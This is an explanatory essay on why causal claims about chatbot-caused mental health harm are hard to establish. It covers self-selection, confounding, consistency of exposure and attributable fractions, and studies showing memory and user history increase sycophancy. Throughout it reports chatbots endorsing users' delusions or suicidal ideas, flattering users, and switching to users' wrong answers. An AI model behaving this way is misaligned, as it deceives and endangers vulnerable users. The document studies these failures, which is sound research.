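# Self-Selection and Personalization as Obstacles to Attributing Harm to Chatbots

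## Who uses which chatbot, and why comparing harm rates misleads

AI chatbots are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) are general-purpose assistants. Replika and Character.AI offer characters to talk to, and their makers market them for companionship. By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

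*AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults used chatbots and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. A product's label is a poor guide to whether people use it this way. In another survey that JCOTS cites, 79% of the British teenagers surveyed had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

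Clinicians, journalists and researchers have described several harms among such users. Some become dependent on the chatbot and suffer when an update changes it. Some withdraw from friends and family and end up lonelier. Others develop delusions (fixed false beliefs). In the worst cases, users have harmed or killed themselves after long conversations in which the chatbot went along with the idea of self-harm or suicide.

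Whether the chatbot caused these harms matters to courts and legislatures. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A California court has gathered a number of such cases into one proceeding, and by the end of July 2026 sixteen states had passed chatbot laws. A law that changes a product's design will prevent harm only if the design was causing it. Public discussion tends to skip the question of whether it was. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, writes that researchers linked extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes, but the article's full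 headline says chatbots "appear to be causing" them.

### Counting people in crisis

The simplest evidence comes from collected reports of harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot damaged their own or someone else's mental health. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 55% of the accounts. Isolation came up in 57%, and four accounts described a suicide. ChatGPT featured in 126 accounts, Character.AI in 15 and Replika in one. These counts don't show which chatbot is most dangerous, because far more people use ChatGPT, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that its share of the reports may reflect its market share.

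An apparent fix is to divide by the number of users, which OpenAI can do. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy). It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The 0.07% figure amounts to about 490,000 people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, or 560,000 if it has 800 million, the number that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive around that time.

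These are users in crisis, which is a different thing from crises that ChatGPT caused. The 0.07% takes in a man who has had a psychotic illness for ten years and also uses ChatGPT, a woman whose mania began last week and who now types all night, and a user whose delusion took shape in the conversation itself. It also takes in some people who are perfectly well. OpenAI warns that a detector for something this rare has to tolerate false alarms, and the arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose that one user in 10,000 were really in crisis, and that the detector caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.06% of everybody else. It would report 0.07%, and six of every seven flagged users would be false alarms. (These error rates are invented. OpenAI did not publish the real ones in its post.)

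OpenAI also points out that such symptoms exist in every human society, so any product with enough users will have some who show them. The figure would therefore be above zero whether ChatGPT had caused none of the cases or all of them. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know how often the same people would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, and nobody has that number. Nor can we conclude from a figure as low as 0.07% that ChatGPT is harmless, because the count misses anyone whose crisis never surfaces in the chat or who has stopped using it because they are in hospital.

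The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concluded that there is "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". It also noted a lack of systematic studies, so this conclusion reflects the state of the research more than the safety of chatbots. The report found that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable, but also that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. Six months later, JCOTS similarly found a growing body of correlations between chatbot use and harm, but little evidence of causal links that would hold across a population.

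### The vocabulary of cause

One clinical case can introduce most of the terms that causal researchers use. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. Her marriage felt distant, her two-year-old was often ill, and she felt pressure about returning to a demanding job. She began using a chatbot for emotional support, occasionally at first, then after some months for several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wished her husband would say that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. She developed paranoid psychosis and recovered over some weeks with medication, sleep, therapy and less chatbot use.

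A *potential outcome* is what would happen to a person under one stated exposure, whether or not they receive it. Let Y(1) be the developer's outcome with the chatbot and Y(0) her outcome over the same year without one, where 1 means psychosis and 0 means none. The effect of the chatbot on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Her doctors know that Y(1) is 1. The chatbot caused her psychosis if Y(0) is 0, but she would have fallen ill anyway if Y(0) is 1. Nobody can observe Y(0), because she used the chatbot that year. Group studies use other people's outcomes to estimate the missing ones, and they go wrong when those people differ from the people whose outcomes are missing.

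A *confounder* is a factor that affects both chatbot use and the outcome, and so distorts a comparison of users with non-users. The developer's loneliness and strain could have pushed her toward the chatbot and, separately, toward psychosis. If a study compared people like her with contented people who never use chatbots, harm caused by strain would appear to be caused by the chatbot.

A *mediator* is a step on the path from the chatbot to the outcome. The developer lost sleep because of her late-night conversations, and Treuer and Incze think this probably made her more prone to paranoid ideas. If so, lost sleep is part of how the chatbot harmed her, and a researcher who compares only users and non-users with equal amounts of sleep will leave out that part and report too small an effect. But poor sleep can also come first. Someone who already lies awake may turn to a chatbot because of it,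 and then insomnia is a confounder that the researcher should adjust for. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher needs to know which came first, and a survey that asks about sleep and chatbot use on the same day does not record this.

*Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect, or an early stage of it, produced the supposed cause. Treuer and Incze themselves raise the possibility that people with an emerging psychosis seek out AI company. In an article from UCSF (2026), Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use might likewise be a symptom. It might also cause an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, or make one that would have occurred anyway start sooner or become more severe. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI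 Cause Psychosis?* Sarma calls it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, and adds that nobody knows for sure.

Causation can also run both ways in the same person. A colleague of Sarma's treats a woman with health anxiety who asks ChatGPT about the same ache twenty times a day. Her anxiety leads her to ask, and the repeated reassurance may be feeding the anxiety, even though each answer is sensible enough.

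The last term, *collider*, means a factor that two other factors both affect. Selecting people by a collider can make those two factors look related when they aren't. Suppose people write to The Human Line Project if their crisis was severe or if the chatbot's sycophancy (its tendency to agree with or flatter a user beyond what the facts support) was blatant. Suppose also that among all users in crisis the two are unrelated, and that one crisis in ten is severe with or without blatant sycophancy. Then every account without blatant sycophancy describes a severe crisis, since its writer had no other reason to send it, but only one in ten of the accounts with blatant sycophancy does, so sycophancy would seem to protect people from severe crises. This rule for writing in is hypothetical, but any sample that people enter because of what happened to them can be distorted in this way. Morrin and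 colleagues call theirs a self-selected convenience sample and rule out causal conclusions from it.

### Two products that are equally dangerous

*Self-selection* means that people choose whether to use a chatbot, which one, and how much. A *vulnerable user* is someone whose condition before using a chatbot raises their risk of the harm being studied. If vulnerable people prefer one product, as lonely people seem to prefer companion chatbots, their vulnerability confounds any comparison of harm rates between products.

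The size of the distortion is easy to underrate. Suppose 40% of product A's users are vulnerable, compared with 5% of product B's. Suppose also that, with either product, 4% of vulnerable users and 0.5% of other users come to harm within a year.

| Per 100,000 users | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmed among them (4%) | 1,600 | 200 |
| Other users | 60,000 | 95,000 |
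| Harmed among them (0.5%) | 300 | 475 |
| All harmed users | 1,900 | 675 |
| Harm rate | 1.9% | 0.675% |

A's harm rate is 2.8 times B's, but A is no more dangerous than B for any given user. A vulnerable person faces a 4% risk with either product. If a regulator banned A and all its users moved to B, which has the same number of users, the ban would prevent no harm. B's rate would rise to about 1.3%, and the regulator might then ban B too.

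Potential outcomes show where the 2.8 comes from. Let Y(A) and Y(B) be a person's outcomes with each product. The gap between the two harm rates splits exactly into two parts:

gap = [rate of Y(A) among A's users − rate of Y(B) among A's users] + [rate of Y(B) among A's users − rate of Y(B) among B's users]

The first bracket is the effect of using product A instead of product B on the people who chose A. Here it is 1.9% − 1.9%, or zero. The second bracket compares two groups of people on the same product, so it measures only how the groups differ. It is 1.9% − 0.675%, or 1.225 percentage points, which is the whole gap. In real data we can see only the total, because nobody has observed A's users using B over the same year.

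The error can even reverse the ranking. If A's makers improve it until it harms 3% of vulnerable users and 0.4% of the others, A becomes safer than B for both groups, but its overall harm rate is 1.44%, still more than twice B's. Case files would mislead in a similar way. In the original example, 84% of A's harmed users were already vulnerable, compared with 30% of B's. A journalist with both sets of files might well conclude that A is especially dangerous to vulnerable people and that B makes healthy people ill.

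Chatbots may still cause harm. The table would look the same whether chatbots had injured everyone in the 4% or all of those people would have come to harm without one. Products can also differ. JCOTS cites a study of simulated adolescent mental health emergencies in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. A higher harm rate among users of companion chatbots could therefore reflect worse replies, more vulnerable users, or both.

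The solution in the example is to compare equally vulnerable users, 4% against 4% and 0.5% against 0.5%. This requires a record of who was vulnerable before they started using the chatbot, and OpenAI's weekly percentages aren't broken down that way.

### A product that changes to fit its user

The second obstacle is that the table treats A as the same product for all 100,000 users. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has already written and, in many products, on *memory*, which is stored information from earlier conversations that the product feeds back to the model. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same chatbots with different simulated users and found significantly more concerning behaviour toward users with a mental health vulnerability than toward healthy ones. *Technological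 folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that could widen such differences, in which a user's beliefs shape the replies, the replies strengthen the beliefs, and the stronger beliefs shape later replies. In 300 simulated conversations between two copies of an OpenAI model, one of them playing the user, paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. No humans took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot copy to adopt particular attitudes, some of them paranoid, so the result shows that the loop can occur, but not how often it does. If it occurs at all, vulnerability both raises a person's risk and changes the product that person gets. Two people who used A for a year may have read quite different replies, and A's harm rate is an average over all its users.

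## Whether "the model caused the harm" is a well-posed claim

If product A responds so differently to different users, "using product A" may cover many different exposures, in which case it is unclear what "the effect of product A" means. Epidemiologists faced the same problem earlier, when they debated whether obesity shortens life.

### One name for many exposures

Under the *consistency* assumption, the outcome we observe in a person who had exposure a is that person's potential outcome Y(a). The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives an example where this assumption fails. Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40 because he exercises less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same 20 kilograms by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. He therefore has no single potential outcome under "a weight gain of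 20 kilograms", because the outcome depends on how he gains the weight.

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, raised this objection to studies that had found a strong effect of obesity on mortality. The studies compared people with different body mass indexes (BMIs) without specifying how anyone would get from one BMI to another. Different methods may lead to different risks of death, even if they bring the same person to the same BMI. Hernán argues that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" isn't a good scientific question. In *Does water kill?* (2016), he made the point with a simpler exposure. Whether a swig of fresh water kills depends on the water, and in 1854 a swig from London's Broad Street pump could give you cholera. He advises adding detail until "no meaningful vagueness remains".

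Some vagueness always remains. Hernán and Robins accept this, and note that a study of running need not record whether people circle the park clockwise. Experts stop adding detail when they agree that more would not change the outcome, though they can be wrong about that.

An exposure with several versions can still have a definite average effect. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the potential outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is its version. In their main example, a is surgery and k is the surgeon. A patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know how patients fare on average with whichever surgeon they are assigned. Researchers can estimate this without knowing who operated on whom, but the answer depends on how the hospital currently assigns surgeons.

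That dependence can be large. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials with identical patients and written protocols. In the first, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the second, the hospital assigns surgeons without regard to risk, and many high-risk patients die after beginners operate on them. Both trials measure the effect of "surgery". A chatbot also matches versions to people with every reply. If it gives its most agreeable replies to the users with the strangest beliefs, the average effect of using it could be much worse than if it gave the same replies to users at random.

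Versions also complicate studies of people who chose their own treatment. The researcher has to adjust for anything that affects both the treatment and its version, such as a health plan that makes surgery more likely and also determines the surgeon. For chatbots, a paid subscription could be such a factor, if subscribers use the product more and also get a different model. Choosing a treatment can itself create a different version of it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) points out that consistency requires an exposure to have the same effect on people who chose it as on people who received it without choosing it. Mothers who choose to start breastfeeding may continue longer than mothers who start because someone told them to, and their babies' weights at three months may differ as a result. Likewise, a man who turns to a chatbot at 2 a.m. because he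 is lonely will probably use it differently from a volunteer in a study.

### Does a cause have to be an intervention?

Many epidemiologists reject the demand that causal claims specify an intervention. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, argue that it leads to an endless regress. If "obesity" is too vague because people can lose weight in different ways, then "exercise" is too vague because people can run, cycle or box. "Running" would then have to be narrowed to "sprinting", and "sprinting" to "sprinting 100 metres". A researcher who had to settle which details matter first could never ask a causal question. The details often don't matter anyway. For example, drugs that lower blood pressure work by quite different mechanisms but generally bring the same benefit.

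Vandenbroucke and colleagues also object to limiting causes to things that people can change. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins existed to lower it. The group's opponents replied that an intervention has to be well defined, but people need not be able to carry it out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce answered in their *Authors' Reply* (2016) that nobody had made clear what an intervention is, or what makes one well defined.

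The computer scientist Judea Pearl goes further, arguing in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the tools people use to change it. He writes P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for the probability of outcome y if X were set to x and everything X does not affect were left alone. This quantity doesn't depend on how X came to be x. On this account, consistency is a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals, so it can't fail in one study and hold in another. Pearl's example is smoking. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people from smoking, and researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs. That knowledge carries over from one country to another, while the effect of an advertising ban depends on how much people there care about advertisements.

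Pearl's argument works well for smoking because lungs respond to the smoke, whatever led the person to light up. It's harder to apply to "using ChatGPT", because users respond to the text on the screen, and knowing that someone used ChatGPT doesn't tell us what text they read. Pearl calls BMI a coarse proxy for obesity, which he thinks researchers should ideally describe by many factors at once. So even on his account, someone has to define the cause being studied. Hernán's demand for a well-defined intervention is easier to meet for chatbots than for obesity, since engineers can switch off a chatbot's memory but nobody can directly set a person's weight.

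Vandenbroucke and colleagues' paper also discusses a self-selection hypothesis that scientists debated in the 1950s. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that some people have a constitution that inclines them both to smoke and to get lung cancer. No trial could test this in a reasonable time, but crude evidence was enough to reject it. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and genes don't spread that fast. Self-selection can affect who takes up smoking, but it can't increase the number of people with the predisposition. The same reasoning could work for chatbots, provided that the harm became common enough to show up in national statistics and nothing else explained the rise.

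### Weights, policy and transcript

People who blame "the model" may have in mind its weights, its response policy or the transcript that one user received.

A language model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how likely it is to produce each next word. They affect no one until a company deploys them, and the same weights can produce very different replies under different standing instructions, memory systems and safety filters. "The weights caused the harm" is therefore about as vague as "surgery caused the death". It becomes definite if we compare two sets of weights and keep the rest of the deployment the same.

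The *response policy* is the rule by which a deployed model turns a user's whole history into its next reply:

reply_t = π(history_t)

The index t counts the turns of the conversation, and history_t is everything the system can use at turn t: the user's messages, the earlier replies and any stored memory. The rule π covers the weights and the instructions, memory system and filters around them. Chatbot replies are usually partly random, so strictly speaking π gives the probabilities of various replies and the outcomes below become risks, but this doesn't change the argument.

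As a user talks with the model, each reply affects her next message, and both go into the history from which π produces the reply after that (the *personalization feedback loop*). Y(π) is whether she has come to harm after a year. Under a different policy π′, the first reply might question her suspicion about a neighbour instead of endorsing it. Her second message would then be different too, and within a month the two conversations might have nothing in common. But after a year she would still either have come to harm or not, and that outcome is Y(π′). The effect on her of having π instead of π′ is Y(π) − Y(π′), and the effect in the population is the average of this difference over all users.

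Users don't have to read the same replies for this comparison to make sense. Hernán and Robins describe a comparable rule for weight: from the age of 40, lose 5% of your BMI every year for as long as it stays above 25. A person who starts at a BMI of 30 loses weight for four years, and a person who starts at 40 loses weight for ten. They go through different things under the same rule, and a trial could compare the rule with another one. (The rule is still incomplete, as Hernán and Robins admit, because it leaves open how people lose the weight.)

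Personalization by itself, then, doesn't make the claim ill-posed, but updates are more of a problem. A company that changes its model, instructions or memory system has replaced π with another policy under the same product name, so a study of "ChatGPT users" over a year may average over several policies. *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) gives a similar example about cycling. A study finds that people who ride 30 miles a week lose weight, but most of the rides happened to be in the hills. Health officials then set up a programme on flat paths, and it doesn't work as the study led them to expect. The paper argues that the study found a real effect, but one that need not carry over to other kinds of riding. Likewise, a study could be right that a chatbot harmed people last year and still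 be a bad guide to the current version.

The *transcript* is the text of one user's conversations. It seems the most natural thing to blame, because any harm the replies did to her came through this text. It is also the hardest to compare with an alternative. We can't replace all the chatbot's replies and keep her messages the same, because she would have answered other replies differently. A clearer comparison changes one reply, perhaps the first that endorsed her suspicion, and lets the conversation continue from there with the same policy and the same user.

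Comparing groups of users by transcript is harder still. It requires *positivity*, meaning that every kind of user compared has some chance of receiving each exposure. Almost every long transcript is unique, so researchers have to sort transcripts into types, such as those with more than ten replies that endorse a delusion. Each type still contains different versions of the exposure, because the endorsements can be mild or emphatic and can come early or late. Users also influence which type their transcript falls into. Someone with a severe delusion will raise it more often and therefore receive more endorsements, even from a fairly cautious chatbot, so severity confounds the comparison.

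### Compared with what?

A causal claim also needs an alternative to compare with what happened. Suppose a lonely man used product A for a year with memory switched on and developed psychosis, and that we could see his outcome in four versions of that year.

| What he uses | His outcome |
|---|---|
| Product A with memory (what happened) | Psychosis |
| Product A without memory | No psychosis |
| Product B | Psychosis |
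| No chatbot | Psychosis |

Without memory, product A would have kept him company in the evenings, but each conversation would have started afresh and his delusion would not have built up. Product B would have endorsed the delusion just as A did, and with no chatbot he would have spent his nights on a conspiracy forum. Product A therefore caused his psychosis if the alternative is the same product without memory, but not if it is product B or no chatbot. His lawyer and the company's lawyer could both make true causal claims and reach opposite conclusions, as long as neither said which alternative they were comparing product A with.

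The relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use chatbots needs to know what would happen without one. Someone choosing between products A and B needs to compare the two, as does a regulator who is considering banning only A and expects its users to move to B. An engineer deciding whether to ship a memory feature needs to compare the chatbot with and without memory. A study of one of these comparisons may provide no evidence about the others.

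The alternative "no chatbot" also has more than one version. Hernán and Robins note that a study of exercise should specify how people would otherwise spend the time, for example rehearsing with a band or watching television. A person without a chatbot might sleep, ring a friend, drink or search the web for evidence to support a paranoid belief. Banning chatbots could therefore help people in a town where company is easy to find and harm people in a town where it isn't.

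*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines people as harmed by an AI companion if they end up worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The invented user above counts as harmed if leaving out the memory is the more responsible design, even though he would have fallen ill without any chatbot. This seems a sensible standard for designers, who can always build something else. But "more responsibly designed" is as vague as "weight loss" until someone describes the alternative design.

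An *estimand* is the exact causal quantity that a study tries to estimate. It specifies the exposure, the alternative it is compared with, and the population. The choice of population can matter as much as the choice of exposure or alternative.

### The same policy in two populations

Suppose a chatbot's policy is to validate a certain false belief whenever a user voices it, and the alternative policy is never to validate it. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumptions that validation is the only way the two policies affect the risk of harm, and that users are equally likely to voice the belief under either policy.

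| | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of voicing the belief | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Risk of harm without validation | 2% | 0.2% |
| Risk of harm with validation | 10% | 0.4% |
| Effect of validation on those who voice the belief | 8 points | 0.2 points |
| Average effect of the policy on the whole group | 4 points | 0.01 points |

The last row is the probability of voicing the belief multiplied by the effect on those who do. To find the average effect on a product's users, we weight the two groups by their size. On a companion app where 20% of users are vulnerable:

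0.20 × 4 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.81 percentage points

On a general assistant where 2% are vulnerable:

0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.09 percentage points

The policy does nine times as much harm per user on the companion app, although both products run the same system. So the policy has no single level of harm. The harm depends on both the policy and the population using it, and it will grow if more vulnerable people sign up, even if the company changes nothing.

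Here the policy causes more harm on one product than on the other, so even perfect trials would give a different correct estimate for each. In the previous section, the two products were equally dangerous, and their harm rates differed only because of who used them.

Hernán and Robins argue that a treatment has no single causal effect, because the effect depends on who receives it. In their example, heart transplants in a family of 20 would raise the death rate from 40% to 60% among the women and lower it from 60% to 40% among the men. The average effect is zero, but that doesn't make the operation harmless for the women. A chatbot that comforts most of its users and harms a vulnerable minority could likewise have an average effect near zero, or even a beneficial one.

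Researchers can deal with this by reporting the effect in each group. If the effect is 4 points in vulnerable users and 0.01 in others, readers can calculate the average for any mixture of the two. But the accuracy of that average depends on how well the groups are defined, and the probability of voicing the belief may change. If a chatbot's warmth encourages vulnerable users to confide in it, and 80% of them voice the belief instead of 50%, the effect on them rises to 6.4 points and the average on the companion app to about 1.3. Tests of how sycophantic a model becomes once it has memory help us estimate π. To estimate the amount of harm from those results, we also need to know who the users are and how they behave.

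### Shares of blame that add up to more than 100%

Among 100,000 users of the companion app, the validating policy leads to 1,368 cases of harm. The alternative policy would lead to 560, so the validating policy is responsible for 808 cases, or 59%. This share is the *attributable fraction*, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. If the vulnerable users had been like everyone else, the validating policy would have led to only 210 cases. By the same calculation, then, vulnerability is responsible for 1,158 cases, or 85%, which brings the two shares to a total of 144%.

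The arithmetic is correct. About 800 people came to harm only because they were vulnerable and the chatbot also validated their belief. Removing either condition would have prevented the harm, so these people count toward both shares. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's 1976 *sufficient-component cause model* explains why. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce the outcome, and each condition is a component. If any component is missing, that set no longer produces the outcome. If a case needed three components, each is responsible for the whole case, so the shares add up to 300%.

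*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that may have been like this. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had been using a chatbot intensively, sleeping too little and taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The chatbot had reassured her that she wasn't crazy. The paper treats AI psychosis as an interaction between person, platform and context, not as the effect of AI alone. This is probably right, but it does not excuse the platform. If her illness required both the chatbot's reassurance and the lack of sleep, a chatbot that withheld the reassurance would have prevented it. So even if vulnerability accounts for 85% of cases, the chatbot may account for more than 15%.

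However, the share of harm attributed to the model's policy is better defined than the share attributed to users' vulnerability. We know how to replace one policy with another, but "if the vulnerable users had been like everyone else" is as vague as "if obese people weighed less". Treating the users' illness, finding them company and keeping them off the app are different interventions, and each might prevent a different number of cases.

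The attributable fraction can also be too low. Suppose the chatbot brings on a man's psychosis in March that would otherwise have begun in October. By the end of the year he has had a psychosis under either policy, so he doesn't count as an extra case, even though the chatbot brought on his illness. Hernán and Robins distinguish the attributable fraction from the *etiologic fraction*, the proportion of cases that the exposure actually produced. The two also differ if an exposure harms some people and protects others. A chatbot that caused 100 crises and prevented 100 different ones would have an attributable fraction of zero. Many people have the etiologic fraction in mind when they speak of blame, but even a randomized trial can reveal it only under strong assumptions. The probability that the chatbot caused a particular person's illness is even harder to work out.

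### How one user's feedback reaches another

In all of these sums, we assume that a user's outcome depends only on the policy she gets. When one person's exposure affects another person's outcome, epidemiologists call this *interference*. Hernán and Robins give the example of a patient who would survive his own heart transplant unless a relative also received one, which would upset him so much that he would die. We can't then speak of the effect of a transplant on him without specifying whether the relative had one. Interference is common with infectious diseases, where one person's vaccination protects another.

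Chatbots create a less obvious route. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, developers optimise many current models for user satisfaction, partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give replies that people rate highly. Sycophancy is a recognised result. Suppose a company pools ratings from all its users for this training. Users who enjoy having their beliefs endorsed rate those replies highly, and the next version endorses everybody's beliefs more readily. In the example above, suppose the chatbot at first validates the false belief half the time, and after an update always does. A vulnerable user's average risk then rises from 4% to 6% because of other users' ratings, even if she has never rated a reply herself.

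Such a loop could spoil a trial. A company might give half its users a validating policy and half a cautious one, and keep training both models on everyone's ratings. If the validated users rate their replies more generously, the cautious model will drift toward validation. The two groups will then become more alike, and the trial will understate the harm. The company could prevent this by freezing both policies until the trial ends. If it instead trained each model only on its own group's ratings, users would still affect others in their group, but not users in the other group.

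Freezing limits a study to the effect of two fixed policies, but a company that launches a chatbot also starts the training loop, in which the ratings it collects this year will shape what people read next year. To measure the effect of the launch, researchers would have to compare whole populations, each with a chatbot trained only on its own members' feedback.

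## Tests of how memory and user history change a model's replies

Training on ratings changes a chatbot for everyone, but most personalization leaves the model unchanged and gives it different text for each user before it replies. Researchers can therefore test personalization fairly easily by putting the same question to the same model with and without a user's history and comparing the replies.

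### What the model reads before it replies

A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so the model itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot's software puts together a text and feeds it to the model. As Dohnány and colleagues explain, this text includes the whole conversation so far and the company's standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*. It can also include *custom instructions*, which the user writes once for all later chats, such as "be encouraging" or "I work nights".

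Memory brings material from earlier chats into new ones. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Software extracts short notes from a conversation, such as "thinks his neighbour is spying on him", retrieves the notes that seem relevant to a later chat, and inserts them into the text that the model reads. Many chatbots also condense a user's history into a standing profile. Some can use personal data from outside the chatbot. Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web searches, and Meta's AI app can draw on activity on Facebook and Instagram (Jain, Park and colleagues, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2026).

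| Route | What it changes | Whose replies change |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The text the model reads | This user's, until the chat ends |
| Custom instructions | The text the model reads | This user's, until she edits them |
| Stored profile | The text the model reads | This user's, until someone deletes it |
| Retrieval from past chats | The text the model reads | This user's, when a search finds a match |
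| Training on users' ratings | The model's weights | Everyone's, from the next update |

Training changes the response policy described in the previous section, while the other routes change the history that the policy takes as input. The user writes much of that history. Someone who tells a chatbot never to contradict him is choosing his exposure, as is someone who downloads a companion app, so self-selection continues after people have picked a product.

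### Agreement with and without memory

Jain and colleagues collected real histories from 38 students at American colleges, who for two weeks sent their everyday queries to a chatbot that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each request ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it contained no hint that the user was at fault. Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's actual conversation, and with a short memory profile distilled from that conversation.

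| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with conversation (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

Memory profiles therefore made no detectable difference to two of the five models. For the other three, the profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation, even though it can't have contained anything about the student that the conversation didn't. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, matters more than the information in it. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the user at all. When the researchers filled the history with unrelated text of the same length, sycophancy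 still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. (Llama's figures are shakier, because long histories often reduced it to gibberish and the researchers had to discard those cases.)

In a second test on two of the models, however, explanations of political topics moved closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation.

The researchers in this study created the profiles themselves. Outside researchers usually reach a model through its *API*, an interface for programmers, which doesn't expose the memory features of commercial chatbots. Bensal and colleagues got closer to real products by testing three memory systems sold to developers: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Their benchmark, MIST, has 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. Each comes with an invented conversation in which a user voices a misconception that points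 to a wrong answer. The model later answers the question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that a memory system extracted from it. The main score is the share of questions that the model gets right without any history but switches to the user's wrong answer when given the conversation or notes.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation, 18.1% with notes from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was far smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

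The notes did more damage than the full conversation, mainly because the software tended to record the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the earlier conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). If the user had then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues also replaced Mem0's notes with a summary that kept both sides of the conversation, and the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8% with no loss of factual recall. The weights, the user and the earlier conversation stay the same when the notes are replaced with the summary or the full conversation, so a lawyer who blamed "the model" for a reply caused by the notes would be blaming the wrong component, and perhaps the wrong company.

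Memory systems pull the model toward whatever the user believes, right or wrong, so they can help well-informed users but are a hazard to deluded ones. When the user had been right in the earlier conversation and the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, stored notes corrected its answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a factorial design to test whether the profile has to fit the user. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented people, and each model answered under 13 conditions. The conditions varied, separately and in combination, whether a one-paragraph profile came before the message, whether it described the right person, and what conversation, if any, came in between. They counted only *inappropriate* agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needed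 challenging.

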